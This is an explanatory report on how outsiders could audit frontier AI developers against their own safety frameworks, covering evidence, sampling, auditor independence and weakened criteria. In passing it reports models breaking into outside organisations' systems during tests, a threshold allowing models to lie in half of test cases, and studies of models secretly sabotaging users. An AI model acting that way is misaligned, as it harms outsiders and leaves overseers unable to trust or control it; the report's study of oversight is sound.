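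The timing of an audit and the period it covers also matter. Homewood and colleagues warn that a company that can commission a review whenever it likes may wait until the signs look favourable. A yearly schedule prevents that, but staff may behave better in the weeks when they expect the auditor. Reviews before each major release would cover the riskiest moments, though a developer will resist a review that can delay a launch. An annual audit that covers all of the past twelve months reduces some of these problems, because staff can't go back and hold a meeting they skipped months earlier. They can still forge the minutes, so the auditor also needs evidence from other sources.

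The auditor and the developer then agree on which parts of the company the audit covers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for looking at the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. The flagship chatbot may have excellent controls while an internal research model with far wider permissions has hardly any. The public interface may be secure while the servers that store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are not. A correct finding can also go out of date when someone loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool.

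In the example, the auditor has to determine what counts as a release. If the framework includes giving a new model to the developer's own staff, the list of 40 decisions should include these internal releases. A developer that counted only public launches might have a much shorter list with no violations on it.

An audit's scope also affects how long its findings stay useful. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance, meaning who decides and who can object. They expect findings about models to become outdated fastest, because users keep discovering new ways around a model's refusals. Governance changes more slowly, so a finding that a company skipped four safety reviews will still be informative when the models in question are obsolete.

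### Turning clauses into questions

Once the scope is clear, the auditor needs a question for each clause and a list of the evidence that would answer it. The example rule is short but contains four things to check.

| Part of the rule | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "each release decision" | Is the list of decisions complete? | Deployment logs, change requests, product announcements |
| "safety review" | Did someone examine the risks that the framework names? | The review itself, an interview with its author |
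| "documented" | Did staff write the record at the time? | The file and its editing history |
| "before" | Was the review complete when the decision was made? | Time stamps on the review and on the approval |

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to audit a developer against its whole safety framework. In one, the reviewer grades each clause as written, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This takes few resources and readers can easily match the grades to the framework, but the grade for a vague clause depends on the reviewer's judgment.

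A control framework takes more work because someone has to list the outcomes each commitment requires, and then the specific controls that support each outcome. In one illustration, the outcome is that a safety case stays accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter, and meeting about it after each release. The reviewer answers yes or no for each control in a sample.

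The third option is a maturity scale, which grades how well developed a process is. For a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous thresholds, the lowest of five levels means the company does little or no forecasting, and the highest means it consistently matches the world's best forecasters. The usual target is the third level. Homewood and colleagues consider a maturity scale more than a compliance review needs, and they are probably right, since the review checks whether the company did what it promised.

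In a control framework, the company, or a firm it hires, normally writes the controls before the review, and they may not cover every way of breaking the clause. In the illustration, two named monitors could attend every meeting and still overlook an error in the safety case, and the reviewer would record a yes for each control even though the outcome had failed. Before testing anything, an auditor should therefore ask whether a company that passed every control could still break the clause, and add controls until the answer is no. Auditors shouldn't review controls they designed, so another firm should draft the full set.

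Some clauses will be hard to turn into specific checks. An auditor can still review the reasoning behind a judgement, but if a clause is too vague even for that, Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer report that compliance cannot be determined and mark the clause for the company to define. This is more useful to readers than passing the company on a generous reading of the clause.

### Access to evidence

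Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers, and in the example each tier would tell the auditor something different.

Structural sources include organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements by managers. From these, the auditor learns that a committee is responsible for reviews. Procedural sources include approval emails, request tickets and internal reports, in which the auditor would find review documents for 36 releases and none for another four. Operational sources include interviews, meetings and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows one task from beginning to end to see how people actually work. An engineer might explain that a director approved one of those four releases by phone. Technical sources include system logs, monitoring tools and tests of the model. They might show that a release went live at 9.10 in the morning but its review was time-stamped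 that afternoon, a fifth deviation that the auditor would not have found from the documents alone.

The higher tiers cost more and expose more secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest familiar precautions, such as logging every file the auditor opens, using a supervised reading room, and splitting the work so that no single reviewer sees everything.

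Auditors mainly need access to people, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he says that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none.

But employees don't always talk to auditors. They may fear retaliation, think that speaking up will change nothing, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. They may also hold shares whose value depends on the next launch. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear instructions from management about what staff may tell the auditor. Such instructions take little effort, and without them a cautious engineer will reasonably ask a lawyer before talking.

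### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with its own demands on time and access.

| Level | Time | Access | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks, at most a few months | Use of several versions of a model from outside, with safety filters on or off; a small amount of internal information; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots done |
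| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and of decisions; interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years for the lead auditor | Full access to the inside of all models; authority to look into any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance, enough to rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |

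They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Audits at these two levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. In the example, an AAL-1 auditor would mostly rely on the developer's own list of release decisions, while an AAL-2 auditor would read the decision records behind it. A developer that took some trouble to conceal a release might deceive both.

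The levels combine time, access and method into one grade, which can hide differences in how certain the auditor is about each clause. An auditor with three weeks and complete access to the release files could be nearly certain about the 40 reviews but know almost nothing about whether anyone could steal the model. A report that gave a level for each main finding, as well as one for the whole audit, would help readers.

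The assurance level also does not indicate how strict the criteria are. An AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a model meets a limit as lax as xAI's limit on dishonesty.

### Why the auditor should open all 40 files

Auditors often examine a sample when there are too many records to check, such as the million payments a payroll company may process in a year. Suppose the auditor of the invented developer picks 10 of the 40 release decisions at random and looks for their safety reviews.

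The four missing reviews can fall among the 40 decisions in 91,390 different ways ("40 choose 4"). In 27,405 of those ways ("30 choose 4"), all four fall among the 30 decisions that the auditor leaves unopened. Because the auditor picked at random, the chance of missing all four is

27,405 ÷ 91,390 ≈ 0.30.

So about three times in ten, the auditor finds all ten reviews complete. The auditor could then truthfully write that the developer had documented a safety review for every decision in the sample. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the developer reviews its models before releasing them, because it didn't do so for one release in ten.

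Finding no gaps in a sample of ten reviews is only weak evidence that all 40 were done. If nine were missing, there would still be a slightly more than 5 per cent chance that a sample of ten would include none of them. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the auditor can therefore say only that fewer than ten reviews are missing, so the company could have skipped nearly a quarter of them.

The sample can mislead even when it includes a missing review. The most likely result, with a probability of about 44 per cent, is exactly one missing review. The developer can call that an isolated lapse, and the auditor has no evidence to contradict this.

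A larger sample only partly solves the problem. If the auditor opens 20 of the 40 files, the chance of missing all four gaps falls to about 5 per cent. But the release that matters most may be the only one without a review, and a sample of 20 misses a single gap half the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, the auditor would have to open 38 files, and opening the last two would then be easier than justifying their omission.

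Checking that all 40 reviews exist, and when they were dated, might take a day or two. The auditor can reserve sampling for tasks too large to do in full, such as reading millions of log entries, or for judging the quality of the reviews, which takes longer.

All of this assumes that the list of 40 decisions is complete. If the developer supplied the list, the auditor should compare it with a record that the developer's safety staff don't control, such as the deployment logs. If the logs show 43 releases, the three missing from the list are the most likely to have had no review, since whoever keeps the list apparently didn't hear about them.

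### Weighing the deviations and reporting them

The auditor now has to decide how much the four deviations matter. Suppose two of the releases were small changes to a filter for one customer. In the third, a staff member examined the risks properly but never wrote anything down. In the fourth, a director skipped the review to meet a launch date, and the release gave a more capable model access to the internet.

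All four broke the rule, and the report should count them all. But "90 per cent compliant" would be a poor summary, because it gives a filter change the same weight as the fourth release. The auditor should consider how much harm each lapse could have caused, whether it was deliberate, whether it is likely to recur, and whether the developer had found and fixed it before the audit. It is best to write down in advance what would count as serious, because once the auditor and the developer know the result, they will be arguing about a particular director.

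The developer should get a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want this to be a fixed part of the process, with safeguards against pressure on the conclusion. If the developer produces one of the missing reviews, the auditor can check the file's history to see whether the review existed before anyone asked for it.

Under ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, the auditor can reach one of several conclusions. An unqualified conclusion would mean that the developer met the criterion in all material respects, and a qualified one that it did so except for the four releases. An adverse conclusion would mean that the developer did not meet the criterion, and a disclaimer that the auditor lacked the evidence to decide. For the invented developer, a qualified conclusion seems right if only the filter changes lacked reviews. If the fourth release is included, an adverse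 conclusion is easier to defend, because the rule failed in the kind of case it was meant for.

The wording also depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the higher of the standard's two levels, the auditor states directly whether the developer complied. With limited assurance, the auditor writes that nothing came to their attention to suggest that it didn't. A casual reader may think these mean the same thing, although the second can be based on much less work.

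Audits also differ in how much the public learns. Technology companies often advertise that they passed a security audit but show the report only to customers who promise confidentiality. The nuclear industry also keeps its peer reviews confidential, although a plant may disclose that one took place. If the invented developer announced only that an independent firm reviewed its release process in 2026, the public could not tell whether the firm found 40 reviews or 36. Homewood and colleagues note that having the reviewer write the summary, as is common in finance, reduces the risk that the company leaves out unfavorable findings. Brundage and colleagues add that findings should be published with the assumptions they depend on and should lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

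Finally, the developer has to respond. It could carry on as before, or delay certain actions, such as the next release, until it complies. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the developer define those actions and the key areas before the review begins, but they allow it to act only on the findings it agrees with. A director who thought the fourth release was fine would presumably disagree with the finding, so the board should decide whether to act on it.

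### What outside reviewers have done so far

Outside assessors at frontier developers have mostly tested models. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outsiders also checked whether developers comply with their safety frameworks. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, describes a process in which internal teams carry out the risk assessments and outsiders confirm results and add expertise where appropriate. An exception is Anthropic's yearly third-party review, which does check compliance but covers only the company's main procedural commitments.

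METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. In October 2025 it published a review of the company's pilot report on sabotage, in which Anthropic assessed whether models already in use might secretly work against the people relying on them. METR agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low, but not with every step of the argument.

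METR used its own expert judgement to assess whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. It did not check whether Anthropic had followed its policy, so reviews like this one are closer to adequacy reviews.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, before its release. It compared the model with other models and with human experts on several sets of questions, including one on practical virology. On a set covering very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.5 beat every competitor's model but did not beat OpenAI's own previous best. OpenAI could use these results when deciding whether the model has reached a threshold, but they do not show whether OpenAI followed its own rules.

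SecureBio works under AEF-1, a standard of minimum conditions for outside evaluations from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio lists what it does to meet the standard:

- It asks for versions of the model without safety filters, to see what someone could do who got past them.
- It discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest, and never takes funding that depends on the results.
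- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public reports.
- It says which versions it could use and for how long, and whether that was enough.
- Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings.

These rules apply to the evaluator and don't bind the developer, as the evaluation of GPT-6 Astra showed. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before its release, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then received only four. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. That allows for shorter evaluations, and four days may be enough to run a prepared set of questions, but it is well short of the few weeks that Brundage and colleagues consider typical for even their lowest level.

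The public knows about the missing day only because SecureBio reported it, so disclosure at least worked as intended here. Short notice is also common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

OpenAI itself measured Astra against its own criteria when it applied the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The work of the assessors it agreed to admit in November looks more like an audit, because Apollo Research is to examine four specific claims. That would measure OpenAI against its own statements, although the four claims cover only a small part of what OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework.

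Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is potentially the broadest. Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). They can watch models in training, follow the decisions about them and talk to staff. Much of their work is testing models and safeguards, but Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, which is a compliance review.

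The announcement of Anthropic's embedded evaluator partnership with Accenture doesn't say which commitments the evaluator would check or what form a conclusion would take. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Without an agreed list of commitments to check, an evaluator could spend a year inside the company and learn a great deal without ever stating whether the company met a particular one. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal is not exclusive and other evaluators are to follow, so a later one could check specific commitments.

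### Payment and dependence

An auditor who follows every step correctly can still have a reason to be lenient with the company. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a small firm may get much of its revenue from one client. Auditors who also sell that client other services have more to lose. Because companies pay for a respected name, auditors want to protect their reputations, but this discourages leniency only if outsiders eventually find out when an auditor was wrong.

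Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture to bring its Claude models to large companies, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A finding by Accenture that Claude was unsafe would therefore damage a product that another part of the firm helps to sell. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this.

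On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". One of their minimum conditions was that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, which Accenture appears not to meet. Anthropic has said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, which amounts to accepting much of the criticism.

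Working inside a company may also make evaluators less willing to criticise it. Chiodo described evaluators who get a desk and a badge, enjoy the Friday drinks and find that the people they should criticise have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the setup was a recipe for "cultural capture". But the same closeness lets evaluators hear about the director's phone call, so rotating them is probably better than keeping them out of the building.

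An evaluator that refuses payment can still lack full independence. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it was in talks to join Anthropic's programme with its own funding. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that has to ask for access each time can lose it after a harsh report.

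Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and an urgent search for other ways to pay for audits.

There is good evidence from another industry that changing who pays the auditor can work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Certain factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

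The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules. These factories no longer chose their auditor but were randomly assigned one, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories soon afterwards. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations. Because the researchers changed assignment, payment and checking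 together, the experiment can't establish how much each contributed.

A safety framework is a much harder case. The law set Gujarat's limit for particles at 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and a factory that emitted 200 could not raise the limit to 250. A developer that finds an auditor too strict can rewrite the clause before the next audit. In Gujarat, a technician with the right instrument could also repeat a reading and show which auditor had been wrong, which made it possible to pay auditors for accuracy. If two auditors disagree about whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, a third can only add another opinion. Random assignment would be awkward too, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and few firms qualified to examine them.

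Most of the Gujarat method would still apply to checkable facts, though. A second auditor, whom the developer neither chose nor paid, could open the same 40 files and check the first auditor's count of reviews.

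## How criteria set by the developer become weak

If a second auditor confirmed all of the first auditor's counts, the public could be fairly sure that the developer had followed its own rules. But a developer can follow a lax rule perfectly and still release a dangerous model. A clean compliance report is stronger evidence of safety when the criteria would let fewer unsafe models through.

### What a pass is worth

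Suppose auditors examine 100 models, 20 of which are unsafe, and apply the criteria without error. A strict set of criteria and a lax set each pass 95 per cent of the safe models, but the strict set passes 20 per cent of the unsafe ones and the lax set passes 80 per cent.

| | Strict criteria | Lax criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass, out of 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Unsafe models that pass, out of 20 | 4 | 16 |
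| All models that pass | 80 | 92 |
| Chance that a model that passed is unsafe | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 16 ÷ 92 ≈ 17% |

Before the audit, a customer who picks one of these models at random has a 20 per cent chance of getting an unsafe one. That chance falls to 5 per cent if the model has passed under the strict criteria, but only to about 17 per cent if it has passed under the lax ones. The customer therefore learns very little from a lax pass, although the two certificates may look the same. A failure also means less under the lax criteria, because only four of the eight models that fail are unsafe, compared with 16 of 20 under the strict criteria.

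More thorough auditing would not help, since these auditors already make no mistakes. A developer that chooses its own criteria has a reason to prefer the lax ones, because 12 more of its models pass under them. All 12 are unsafe, and its safe models pass as often as before.

These figures are invented, and nobody could replace them with real ones without knowing which of today's models are unsafe. But there are documented cases of criteria becoming lax. The developer can set a threshold too high, word a rule so loosely that hardly anything would breach it, leave out a risk, or amend a rule when it starts to restrict what the developer does.

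### Thresholds set too high

xAI's limit on dishonesty, which allowed a model to lie in up to half of the test cases on the MASK benchmark, is an unusually clear example because xAI published the number. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes what happened next. (Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them.) A week after publishing the limit in August 2025, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

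xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. An auditor would probably report the coding model as a deviation, or at least report a dispute about the rule's scope. But Grok 4.1 Thinking would pass, and a customer who saw only that verdict might take it for an honest model.

Showing that a threshold is too high is usually harder, because developers rarely say how much risk they accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked twelve companies' frameworks for a risk tolerance, meaning the maximum acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. A reviewer can only say that such a threshold seems high. If a developer stated that it would accept at most a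 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people, the reviewer could argue that a particular threshold allows more risk than that.

A developer can also weaken its criteria by deleting a lower threshold. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy replaced this threshold and the one above it with a single test, a twofold acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic had said that month that it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the entry-level researcher threshold.

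The new threshold may be closer to the point of real danger, and Anthropic's Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. But the company no longer has to make that case when a model can do an entry-level researcher's job.

### Wording too vague to breach

When a clause has two plausible readings, the company can choose between them after it knows what each would require. One such clause led to a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it classified as High for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, that classification calls for safeguards against misalignment. Gallagher reports that OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on a later page that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

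In its defence, OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to test for that ability. On this reading, OpenAI must apply the safeguards only when a model shows an ability that the company can't reliably measure, so it is hard to see what evidence could show a breach. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the original wording was not ambiguous. If they are right, an auditor should have reported a deviation, but no independent body existed to settle the question before OpenAI released the model.

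Google's framework requires a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google had carried out further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

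A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. Google may have run every test its framework required. Still, most people would call a rise from 31 to 85 per cent a material increase, and the spokesperson first answered that the old evaluations were enough.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one briefly, whether or not it then pauses.

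### Risks left out

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of outside organisations during the companies' tests, which were supposed to measure what the models could do in a controlled setting. The models harmed outsiders before anyone had decided whether to release them.

Frameworks mostly address stages other than development and harms larger than a break-in at one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers hacking, but it requires safeguards during development only for a Critical model, and it is meant to prevent far greater harm. An auditor who checked only those rules might have found no deviation even in the week of a break-in.

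GovAI notes that Anthropic had dropped references to cyber operations, along with radiological and nuclear risks, in version 3.0 of its policy without explaining why. Cyber operations had never been a formal category in the policy, only a capability under assessment. GovAI suggests that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that judgement may be correct. A threshold for hacking skill would not necessarily have prevented a badly isolated test, though a rule about how to isolate tests might have.

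A developer can't write a rule for a danger nobody has thought of, but it can commit to looking for such dangers, for example by asking outsiders to attack a model without telling them what to look for. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored near zero on such commitments. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking, and don't define a process for noticing new ones.

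### Amending a rule when it starts to bind

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard safety policies that became inconvenient. The case people cite most often came nineteen months later, when Anthropic dropped its public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

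The promise was based on AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It activated the third level in May 2025 to protect against people with modest resources who wanted help with chemical or biological weapons. It left the higher levels largely undefined, but staff generally understood them to require protection against hackers working for governments.

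Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened its requirements for more capable future models. For example, security that could stop state hackers from stealing a model had been required at higher levels but became a recommendation for the whole industry.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. By 2 April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of these goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Launching projects is an easy goal to meet, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

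Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. The July version adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but an auditor could hardly test that statement.

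Suppose that in 2027 an Anthropic model crosses the threshold for automated research, a careless rival is three months behind, and state hackers could still steal the model. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have deviated from its criteria by carrying on, unless it invoked an exception for dangerous rivals. Under the new one, it can admit the danger in a published Risk Report and explain why it is going ahead, and an auditor can truthfully report full compliance, even though the model and the threat from hackers are the same under either policy.

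Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. One is that the overall risk depends on all developers, so if a careful company pauses and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Another is that a single company may be unable to put some of the higher safeguards in place. The research organisation RAND says that the highest security level it defines is not currently possible and would probably need help from government security agencies. Anthropic also found that governments had moved slowly, and that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company considered defining the higher safety levels in a way that made compliance easy, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

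### Karnofsky's explanation

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he began pushing for the change a month later and sees it as correcting design flaws.

He thinks the old policy worked well when its target was difficult but achievable. It led Anthropic to build filters that resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its restrictions. Many departments had to cooperate on this, and they did so because the goal was public and had the leadership's support. But he saw no plausible way to make the models safe from state hackers in the time available, short of a pause, or something close to one, lasting perhaps years. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would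 reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

This also affected how the company assessed risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would require a slowdown or pause that could do the company extreme damage and, in Karnofsky's view, do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest if a worrying conclusion doesn't force the company to stop.

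Critics had suggested that a pause would at least warn the world. Karnofsky answers that there may be a long period when a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its third safety level, and despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if Anthropic stopped work during such a period, it would look deluded, and some rivals close behind would see an opportunity. He accepts that a pause could be right in the future, but has little confidence that anyone can specify the conditions for one in advance.

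The pressure he describes is a problem for any strict rule whose trigger the company judges for itself. If crossing a threshold has drastic consequences, staff have a stronger reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it, so a harsher penalty can result in more unsafe models passing. Anthropic dealt with this by removing the penalty. It could instead have kept the penalty and let an outsider judge whether the model had crossed the threshold.

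### The critics' answer

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly instead of waiting until it needed to break the rule. He still thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make future trust and coordination harder. In his view, statements of intent are all that remain, and outsiders can only decide whether to trust the people who make them.

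Karnofsky and his critics disagree about how firm the pledge ever was. The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it. From its second version, it also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, once rebuked a critic who said the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear. Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were and never claimed that the company wouldn't change them. Karnofsky concedes that the policy gave the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

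In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one reader wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the duty to pause, and that some had made career decisions because of that duty. Karnofsky replied that he would never have agreed that only the details would change, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Another reader argued that Anthropic treats the lack of political will as something it cannot change, when its chief executive could help create that will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. The comments also mention that Anthropic's leaders stand to become extremely rich if the company goes public, as does Karnofsky through his marriage.

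Mowshowitz's comparison of the old and new exceptions is harder to answer. The old escape clause applied when a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, and when Anthropic would add little to the danger. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can cross the threshold first. The argument that careless rivals would otherwise set the pace justifies keeping up with them, but not obviously crossing the threshold before they do.

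GovAI's analysts disliked version 3.0 at first but later came to view it more positively. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either paused, losing its place at the frontier, or invoked the escape clause. Invoking the clause would have encouraged the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when this was false. They prefer its choice to drop the pledge openly and report more, but they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without reporting more. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that it fully controls, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

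Few people on either side believe that Anthropic would have paused. If they are right, the old rule was less strict than it looked, and readers who trusted it overestimated what a clean compliance report would have meant. Version 3.0 made this easier to see, which helps auditors, though it also removed the strictest rule they could have applied.

### Rules that loosen when a rival is careless

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards, without amending the framework, if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, but this may not constrain it much.

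Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter stops 60 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 61 per cent and still be the more protective of the two. It would have to argue that the overall risk had barely changed, but this becomes easier to argue as the rival's filter gets weaker. The argument has some merit, because refusing a request prevents little harm if another model will answer it. But if every developer had a clause allowing this, the most careless one could set the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

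Anthropic's current policy also refers to rivals, but it starts from weaker safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless. Now, as GovAI explains, it strengthens its safeguards if it has a clear lead or its competitors do the same. Most of the time, Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the old policy, the strict safeguards stayed in place in that case. Now its duty to match competitors applies only if it has strong evidence about every relevant one, so the duty doesn't apply if even one of them is secretive.

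One of the new clauses could raise standards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a release in the meantime.

### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

Two groups have graded developers' criteria against standards the developers didn't write. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They published each of the 780 scores with quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

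The scoring study's criteria come from a model of good risk management by Siméon Campos and others, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Campos also worked on the study. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. This makes it harder for a company that scored 18 per cent to argue that nobody could do better yet. The table shows where the gaps are.

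| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

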